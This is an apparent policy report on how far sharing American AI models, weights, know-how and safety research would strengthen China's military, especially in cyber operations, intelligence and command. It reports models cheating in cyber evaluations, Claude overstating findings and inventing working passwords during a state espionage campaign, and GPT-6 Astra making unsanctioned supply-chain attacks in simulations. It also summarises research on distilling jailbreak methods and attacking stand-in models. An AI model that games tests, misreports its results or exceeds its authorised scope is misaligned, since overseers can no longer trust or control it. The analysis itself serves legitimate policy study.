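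This paper became the best-known example in a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published at the end of July 2026 by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Sunny Cheung of Jamestown had analysed over 60 of the papers and that Reuters had found about two dozen more military-linked cases. According to the full Reuters report, as carried by NDTV, the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code. The abstract by You and colleagues mentions no military code, and sending such code to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose of the project. More likely, the unit sent ordinary code to GPT-3.5, as Su and McMillan did, and planned to use the student model on sensitive code inside military networks.

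It is unclear what the unit does. Reuters describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) says it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

Several other cases in the review also used American models. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and moderation. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, but that didn't stop the researchers from using it. Cheung describes a project by Xidian University and a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary police force. The researchers collected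 eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, and corrected the weaker ones by hand before using them as training data.

Other papers use distillation to fit a model onto small hardware, and the Reuters report does not mention an American teacher model for these. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to run on drones, so that the drones could analyse live video for navigation and targeting even after losing contact with their operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. According to Cheung, engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group did something similar with surveillance models for street cameras. None of this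 requires a foreign supplier to share anything, but a recipient of shared weights could also use distillation to put part of a large model's ability onto a drone too small to run the whole model.

Some of the military research concerns attacks on models. Cheung cites a survey by researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University that proposes distilling the know-how for breaking through models' safeguards into small, fast tools. A group from the Air Force Engineering University and other PLA institutions distilled several teacher models into a stand-in for a closed model, so that it could practise attacks on the stand-in. Chinese military researchers also worry about attacks on their own models. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University published a paper on the risk of someone reverse-engineering a model from its public answers, and proposed ways to hide what those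 answers reveal.

The review has weaknesses as evidence of military strength, because research papers describe experiments and the review doesn't establish that any unit uses these tools. Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung infers that the PLA can now do at least what the papers describe. That may be true of its researchers, but many prototypes built in military laboratories never reach a unit.

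Cheung also reads some papers too broadly. Cheung cites one as an example of hiding distillation from the teacher model's owner, but its title and Cheung's own endnote indicate that it uses distillation to hide a tampered model inside a system that several parties train together. Three endnotes also seem to be attached to the wrong claims, apparently because they were swapped. Cheung's most striking evidence that leading Chinese models learned from American ones comes from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. When the team bypassed the models' usual self-descriptions, the output of Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and the output of DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. This is suggestive, but a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot conversations posted online.

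The more important limit is that a student learns only part of what its teacher can do. Su and McMillan note that small models trained to imitate all of ChatGPT tend to fail on questions unlike their training examples, while a student with a single task can come close to its teacher. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation moves "selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system" and does not make anyone independent of frontier AI. Cheung worries most about the copying of teachers' step-by-step reasoning, which is among the most expensive abilities to develop. A student trained on worked solutions may gain some general skill, so a supplier would lose more if those were copied than if one-sentence descriptions of code were.

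Specialists disagree on how much distillation can advance a country's AI industry. Cheung calls it essential to the rise of Chinese AI in the summary but "not decisive" in the conclusion. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the teacher model's answers come from American computers, so a Chinese developer can save its own scarce chips for other work. The Chinese company Moonshot denied the Trump administration's claim that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. There is a much stronger case that distillation gives armed forces cheap, narrow tools than that it gives them a frontier model.

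A supplier can see every question and still not recognise distillation. Two million questions about open-source code could easily come from a software company, and Chan notes that distillers have spread their requests across networks of accounts to hide where they come from. Closing those accounts stops new answers, but the student model keeps working. A threat to cut off the service still has some force after distillation, because the recipient would lose access to the teacher model's broad ability and to every later version.

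### Training know-how

Know-how requires the most from a recipient, which has to supply the chips, electricity, data and engineers for a full training run and then tune the resulting model for military use, as it would a model built by someone else. The know-how alone would be close to useless to a state without an AI industry. China already has most of the resources needed. Its main shortage is advanced chips, so it would benefit most from methods that get more out of each chip.

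The training settings that FitzGerald and colleagues published are a small example of know-how. One setting, the learning rate, controls how far the weights move at each step of training. In three otherwise identical runs, raising it tenfold led to about four and a half times as many errors on infantry questions. The team needed dozens of runs to learn this and a few other lessons about fine-tuning, which a reader can now learn in an afternoon. Developers of frontier models make similar discoveries at a much larger scale, where one failed run can cost millions of dollars, but they rarely publish what they learn.

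Know-how also carries over from one model to the next. If a state learns a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, it can train as if it had twice as many chips. The benefit applies to every model it trains until better methods replace this one.

A supplier can stop holding seminars and exchanging staff, but it can't take back what people have already learned. Know-how also can't have safeguards built into it, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can filter a hosted service's answers. A method for keeping a long training run stable works equally well for a hospital's model and a missile designer's. The supplier would know whom it had taught but might learn very little about what they went on to build.

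Know-how is therefore the most serious thing to share, if the recipient doesn't already have it. China already has a good deal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft set up a research laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open models. Know-how can also flow the other way. In 2015 a team at the same laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models and that developers everywhere adopted. An American developer could still teach a Chinese one only what neither side has published, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that is.

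### Safety research

Some of the safety research that Washington and Beijing may exchange could also make a rival's models stronger. Bucknall and colleagues assessed areas of technical safety work for four risks of cooperation. Working together could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the leader. It could also expose secrets about other technologies, such as the weak points of a power grid, or let a partner do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in software that both sides use. They concluded that rivals can more easily cooperate on verification mechanisms and shared protocols than on research infrastructure and evaluations.

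Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. They mostly confirm things the developer already knows, so it learns little from them about building better models. The dangers are that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its chips and security systems, or that a partner might build a secret weakness into the checking tool in order to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules on whom to tell. They contain only what all the parties already know, so sharing them gives away almost nothing. The main risk is political, because states often use standards bodies to promote their own industries.

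Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, are riskier. A good test of dangerous abilities tries to draw out a model's best performance, and the same methods help anyone who wants to use those abilities. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A military laboratory can also use a test's scores as a target for training. Testing cyber abilities may reveal secrets about a country's own networks. Bucknall and colleagues are less worried about tests for problems such as false or biased answers.

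Infrastructure means shared computers and software for research. Shared computers can train almost anything, including weapons software, though a partner that helps run them is more likely to notice such use. Bucknall and colleagues expect that general testing software such as Inspect, which the British government's AI safety body created, would probably not expose sensitive information. FitzGerald and colleagues used Inspect for every evaluation in their paper, including the ones that guided the training of their military model. This revealed no British secret, so the assessment by Bucknall and colleagues holds, but a safety tool still helped build a military model. The help was probably small, because a competent team could write similar software itself.

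Some safety methods directly improve a model in ways any army would want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model less likely to say harmful things and better at following instructions.

These ratings are the judgement of experts, many of whom work on AI safety, and they don't measure how much military strength a rival would gain. There is at least one encouraging precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Washington wanted Soviet weapons to be safer from accidents, and early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. By this reasoning, the risk of the exchange of testing practices that Bessent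 expected would depend on what was shared. Agreeing on when developers should test a model and whom they should tell would be a protocol and fairly safe, but handing over the tests for cyberattack ability would not be.

### The routes compared

The effort in this table is for a recipient such as China, which already has capable engineers and a large AI industry.

| What the supplier shares | Effort to convert | Visibility to the supplier | Reversibility |
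|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Low: months or less to tune a small model, and more computing power for a frontier one | None after the handover | None, though the model goes out of date |
| Hosted access, used directly | Very low, but unsuitable for secret work | High, though a civilian front can hide the user | High: the supplier can end the service |
| Hosted access, distilled | Low for a narrow task, high for broad ability | Partial: the supplier sees the questions but often not their purpose | Partial: the supplier can stop new answers but can't recall the student |
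| Training know-how | High at first, then spread over every later model | Low: the supplier knows whom it taught | None |
| Verification mechanisms and protocols | Little to convert | High, if both sides develop them together | None, but it matters little |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Moderate: the recipient needs a model to train against them | Low once the recipient has the tests | None |
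| Shared research computers | Low | High, if the supplier helps to run them | Partial: access can end, but the recipient keeps any model it has copied out |

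## How much does a general-purpose model add to cyber operations?

Cyber operations are probably the first military work to benefit once an armed force has a capable model. These operations break into other people's computer networks to steal information or disrupt whatever the networks control. The tools are programs, and writing programs is one of the things general-purpose models do best. Operators can use a working attack program the same day a model writes it, with almost none of the production delay that slows most other military gains. A better missile design, for example, still requires a factory to build the missile and a ship or truck to carry it.

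### Finding a flaw to fix it or to use it

Attackers usually get into systems through vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let someone do what its designers meant to prevent. Defenders look for the same mistakes in the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and running the program to check. Once they find a mistake, the defender writes a patch, which corrects it, while the attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses it to take control. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious.

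If this is right, a model that gets better at programming should get better at attack without anyone intending it. Anthropic says this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model for its cyber abilities. They attribute those abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching.

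Anthropic's models improved abruptly at writing exploits. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can reach on the computer, so none of these exploits would have taken over a real user's machine on its own. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

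Nobody outside Anthropic can check its claim about training. The word "explicitly" also may not rule out ordinary programming exercises that include security bugs. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had done nearly as well on some of the same tests, which fits the idea that attack skill comes with general progress, though both companies could have trained on similar material. If Anthropic is right, a supplier that wants to share a strong programming model without attack skill has to remove that skill deliberately, and the model would probably lose some programming ability too.

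Finding flaws and exploiting them are still slightly different skills. A month before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. For about one model generation, then, a supplier could have shared a model that helped defenders more than attackers.

### A simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network, or cyber range, named The Last Ones. The model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from this range. The model has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and take programs apart to learn how they work. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into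 nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

The model gets standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. It also starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether the model could have broken in.

| Model | The Last Ones: complete attacks | Cooling Tower: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
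| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | none |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress, because with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

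The later version's success on Cooling Tower is more informative. This second range involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. An attack on a port or power station in a crisis would go through these systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

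A 30% success rate would be high enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. In the range, failed attempts have no consequences, because there are no human defenders, few of the usual defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, the first failure might warn the defenders and make the next four attempts much harder. An intelligence agency could lose even more, because defenders who recognise its methods in one place can look for them elsewhere.

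AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The test range is also short compared with a serious operation, which can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+*, a post by Irregular, which tests models' attack skills.

AISI expected models to do better with more than 100 million tokens, so these scores may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. But AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have come from shortcuts that a real network wouldn't offer.

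### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also measures models on a larger collection of small, self-contained tasks, such as reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program or exploiting a website. Experts timed themselves on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI estimated how long the others would take. A model's time horizon is how long an expert takes on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

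In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had gone well beyond both trends, and that AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

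The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for general software tasks from the results of METR, a research nonprofit. The newest models are harder to measure because the test has too few difficult tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the range budget.

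From September to late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no new results for the ranges or the time horizon. The most useful newer evidence comes from OpenAI and Irregular, which tested one of OpenAI's models.

If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a supplier that shares only a year-old model keeps a large advantage, because that model can handle tasks about a sixth as long as the newest one can. But a rival's operators would use the old model against hospitals, ministries and companies whose software may not have improved nearly that fast. The danger to those targets depends on how capable the model is, however far ahead the supplier has moved. A rival may not need the old model, because AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

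### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cyber ability if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

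In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to reach the level. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that began when a browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

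OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious, recently disclosed browser flaws, because Astra might have seen the answers to an older test during training. In the new test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws.

The published evidence describes attacks on only one browser and one operating system, but the definition's first condition refers to many critical systems. OpenAI may have more evidence that it can't publish while the flaws are unpatched. It also had reason to be careful in choosing the label, since it had delayed parts of Astra's development and would at first limit the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

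Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a partial check, though the company did the work with OpenAI. Its main test has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular predicted the difficulty of the challenges poorly, as Astra solved 39% of the "hard" ones and 30% of the "medium" ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

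In a separate set of smaller tasks, Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, or evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. So a general gain in ability improved a skill that attackers share with defenders but barely changed one that matters mainly to attackers. One company's tests of two models can't establish a rule, but the result is encouraging for defenders because the ranges also leave out detection.

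Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI describes its browser and operating system as hardened. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser example, the sandbox was turned off, and Irregular notes that a complete attack would also need to escape the sandbox.

### A real campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said it was sponsored by the Chinese state, with "high confidence" according to Fortune (2025). The full account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), gives no evidence for the attribution, so outsiders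 have to rely on the company's judgement.

Human operators chose the targets. The model then scouted the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It worked on several targets at once. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the final choice of what data to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

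Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company took ten days to map the operation and closed accounts as it found them.

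The 80 to 90% figure is not the share of labour saved, because the model made thousands of requests at its peak, several per second, and a human hacker would have skipped many of them. If the operators did only 15% of the work that such a campaign would otherwise require, each could run almost seven times as many operations. If checking the model's false claims took up another 10% of that work, each could run four times as many. That would still be a large gain for a force with few skilled people, but it would come from running more operations of a familiar kind.

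The attackers' tools were ordinary too, mostly open-source programs that professional security testers use. Their own engineering went into connecting those programs to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the month Anthropic detected the campaign, had a horizon of only 16 minutes in AISI's test. A state can evidently get useful work from a model that fails at long tasks if its engineers can divide an operation into short tasks and its staff check the results.

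Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that they included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a workshop run by Chinese undergraduates to produce exploits. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company now sees state hackers and criminals using AI to carry out large parts of attacks, often with people only supervising. Anthropic can only see activity on its own service, and such reports make its product look more important to the security-minded customers it sells to. But OpenAI and AISI have found similar abilities in their tests, so the general trend is credible.

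### Defenders gain as well

A rival that receives a strong model can use it to protect its own networks, and so can everyone else. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected software makers early access so they could start fixing the flaws. One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw. AISI used several frontier models to look for flaws in its own research platform, and all of them found problems worth fixing.

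Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They cite the precedent of the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. Attackers used fuzzers, as people had feared, but fuzzers are now a basic part of how developers secure their software. Models could follow the same course, because a company can search its code for flaws before attackers have access to it.

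They also warn that the transition may be tumultuous. When they wrote, fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were completely patched. A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new code reveals the mistake. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could go from the public notice of a flaw to a working exploit without human help, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Anyone slow to install the update is then in more danger than before the patch came out. A military that keeps old equipment running for decades may be slow to update, and so may a hospital.

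Defensive use of a model can also give one rival an advantage over another. Suppose the United States shared a model with China and China used it only to repair software in its tax offices and telephone networks. China would have kept to civilian-only terms, but American intelligence agencies might lose ways into those networks they had relied on. China's spies would lose some access too, because both countries use much of the same software, such as Linux and the major browsers, and repairing a flaw there would close it to both sides. If each side fixed its own systems and neither had more access to lose than the other, both would end up safer. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the potential losses are equal, because neither government publishes which foreign networks it has entered.

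### What changes for a strong cyber force

Novices probably gain the most relative to what they could do before. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes agents that can write and run attack scripts a beginner could not. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's report found that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. That claim is too strong for the best state units, which also have informants, stocks of unpublished software flaws and years of access to foreign networks. But the finding does suggest that a state such as China would gain less from AI's hacking skill than a weaker country would.

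A strong force would gain volume. Skilled operators take years to train, and a model that did most of the routine work would let the same staff pursue many more targets at once, including ones that weren't worth an expert's time before, such as small suppliers to a defence company. A force that could turn a new patch into an exploit within hours could reach many networks before their owners installed the update. GTG-1002 apparently relied on volume in this way. Anthropic found signs that, after stealing what it wanted, the group passed its access on to other teams, which a lone criminal doesn't have.

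The benefit is less clear for the targets that would matter most in a war. Military command networks have active defenders, and some have no connection to the internet. No published test shows a model breaking into such a network. Astra failed every elite challenge and barely improved at evasion, though the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview suggests that such limits may not last.

A state also has to control the agents it uses. RAND's team saw one model build on a break-in that a different model had made earlier, which saves an attacker time and makes it harder to work out who was responsible. In September 2026, AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within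 its authorised scope. In OpenAI's test, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to 56% of the time. The two tests put the model in different situations, and both results may be right. An agent that attacks the wrong target is a nuisance for a criminal, but for a government it could expose a secret operation or start a crisis. A careful government would therefore have its operators approve each important step and accept fewer operations.

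A state that already has strong hackers and good models of its own would therefore gain most from being able to run a shared model without the provider being able to cut off access. Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 only because the group was using a hosted service.

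## How much does a general-purpose model add to intelligence, command and weapons?

A general-purpose model should add most to intelligence, less to command and least to weapons. Intelligence analysts mostly read and write, so their work is closer to what a language model does than any other military work except cyber operations. A commander also needs current reports from sensors and has to trust the model's advice enough to act on it. A weapon has to recognise things and move, usually with a small computer far from any data centre.

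Most of the public evidence about military demand comes from China. Researchers have thousands of tenders and award notices, which show what PLA units want and what they have paid for, but almost no independent tests of what works.

The largest collection of tenders comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It defines "AI-related" broadly, including virtual-reality equipment and data storage as well as language models. The collection doesn't include secret purchases, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system. Most projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably trials. The tenders are no longer online and the paper doesn't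 cite individual documents, so outsiders can't easily check its interpretation of them.

### Intelligence

Open-source intelligence comes from public material such as news, social media and company records. PLA units want software to collect, translate and summarise this material. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to translate Ukrainian documents, translate English audio and video as it streams, recognise the voices of important leaders, and write weekly and monthly reports. One unit wanted a program to predict how certain kinds of events would develop.

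The best public evidence that models can do such work comes from how CSET did its own study. Its researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to help pick out the AI-related tenders, translate them into English and extract the main details. They checked a sample of the results but published no error rate, and they went back to the Chinese text for the documents they analysed closely. A small team could therefore read a foreign army's tenders in bulk using a cheap model not adapted for military work, though it still needed people who read Chinese.

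Chinese patent applications describe more ambitious systems. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, found PLA applications for models that write Chinese news briefs from English websites, summarise reports, and turn online news into databases of political events. In October 2024, a research institute of the state-owned arms maker Norinco applied for a patent on a model meant to help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to judging the results. Its engineers would fine-tune ChatGLM, an open Chinese model family, on public material, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical data on weapons. Military specialists would check and add to the training examples.

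China's patent office granted the Norinco patent in May 2025, but the grant is weak evidence of how well the system works, because patent examiners judge whether an idea is new and don't test performance. Haver didn't check the technical claims either, and warns that developers have an incentive to exaggerate.

Evidence of purchases is thinner. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, in Chinese military procurement records. Only three were likely purchases, or attempts to buy, for intelligence work:

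- An unnamed military or defence-industry body wanted a model to process internet data, answer questions and write reports. It also ordered precise translation by people.
- A probable PLA buyer wanted early warning of infectious disease, which is closer to public health than to spying.
- A shipbuilding research institute wanted tools for preparing documents for a model, and specified an "OpenAI interface".

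Haver takes the last phrase as a sign that the institute was seeking OpenAI's technology. This inference is weak, because DeepSeek and many other suppliers copy the format of OpenAI's interface so that customers can switch easily. Another fifteen projects looked plausible, but the documents were too vague to confirm them.

The strongest evidence of actual use comes from a seller, the Chinese data company TRS. It said in its 2024 annual report that several defence departments and two PLA universities were customers for its open-source intelligence model, one of a family it built on DeepSeek. TRS's whole open-source intelligence business earned about $3.4 million that year, and the company claimed to have added 90 defence customers, so most of them must have been paying very little.

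PLA researchers have doubts about these tools. The team that made ChatBIT, the military chatbot tuned from Llama, wrote that current language models invent too much for analysts to use them directly. Others worry that foreign agencies will plant fake documents and videos for Chinese software to collect.

Official ideology may also distort the results. Haver expects developers who want military customers to favour models that follow the Communist Party's line. A model trained on slanted analysis would probably repeat the slant, and might reinforce what Haver describes as a reported tendency in China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners. Researchers at the People's Public Security University of China, which trains police, fear instead that ChatGPT will bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Neither Haver nor the Chinese researchers measured these effects.

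If Haver is right, a shared American model could help a Chinese analyst more than its test scores would predict, because its account of Washington's intentions might be less slanted. The supplier might welcome this, since a rival that understands American intentions is less likely to start a war by mistake. But a recipient with the weights could retrain the model to follow the party line, and analysts who have to please their superiors could ignore a foreign model's output.

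Image analysis depends less on language models because it mostly uses computer vision, meaning programs trained to find particular objects, such as ships, in pictures. A language model can make these programs easier to use. In one PLA patent application, a small Llama model identifies the satellite data needed for an analyst's request and starts the processing. According to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026), a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. An analyst with such a system could ask in plain words for work that used to require a specialist.

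Propaganda uses many of the same abilities. One PLA unit wanted a system to gather public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and swap faces in the videos. Another wanted to use DeepSeek with "psychological attack" systems. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military listed three military uses of language models, according to DefenseScoop (2025): writing code for cyber operations, answering questions to help with decisions, and tailoring content for influence operations.

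### Command

Headquarters staff gather reports, compare options and write orders. Decision support systems, such as the American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta, are software that does part of this work. PLA units asked for systems that would follow world events, combine reports on the same target from several sources, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

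Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want these systems especially because its leaders don't trust their officers' decisions. If so, a model that gave sound advice would be more useful to the PLA than to an army with better officers. That distrust might also lead generals to follow the model over an officer who was right.

The PLA adopted DeepSeek quickly. According to Haver, military procurement documents first mentioned it in February 2025, a month after the company released its R1 reasoning model. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters journalists saw a dozen PLA tenders that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (*Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*).

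More recent records suggest that the PLA treats models as interchangeable. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), it cited a January 2026 request for command-system servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. In October 2024, another buyer asked for models from the Chinese developer Zhipu on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. A buyer that can swap one model for another could quickly start using a shared American model.

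In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick of CSET announced a study of PLA purchases of language models, based on three years of procurement documents. It may give a fuller account, but it doesn't appear to have come out by late November. Their preview gives examples, such as a DeepSeek-based system for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, but doesn't count the purchases.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The speed is believable if the assessments were shallow, because a few servers working in parallel could write a sentence or two about each scenario in that time. The comparison with people makes less sense, because the planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds without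 a break, which nobody could do with any care. A useful test would compare the system's choices with those of experienced officers, which the claim as reported does not do.

According to Cheung and Lau, evaluators at Chinese defence research institutes saw DeepSeek's response times fluctuate and had trouble reproducing results on a poor network. Some of the tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

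In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that the weaknesses of ChatGPT-like technology could have catastrophic consequences in command systems. An analyst can correct a bad summary the next day, but a commander who acts on a bad recommendation may lose a ship. Officers therefore have to check the model's advice, which uses up some of the time it saves. The reliable gains for a headquarters now are probably in paperwork, such as drafting reports and searching regulations.

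### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied what the PLA paid for. They collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so this was a tiny part of the budget, though secret contracts would add to it. The number of awards was growing. The PLA published 1,249 between May and December 2024, up 20% from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. (McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

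The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two. Of these, 243 (72%) were firms that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies earned the most, at $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the 243 firms.

Many of these firms may have state ties they don't report. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for a decision support system. Its ultimate owners include executives of iFlytek, a voice-recognition company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

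Cheung and Lau found that private companies also won most of the PLA's contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest winners was 100 Trust, a company from Shanxi province that sells servers built around Huawei chips.

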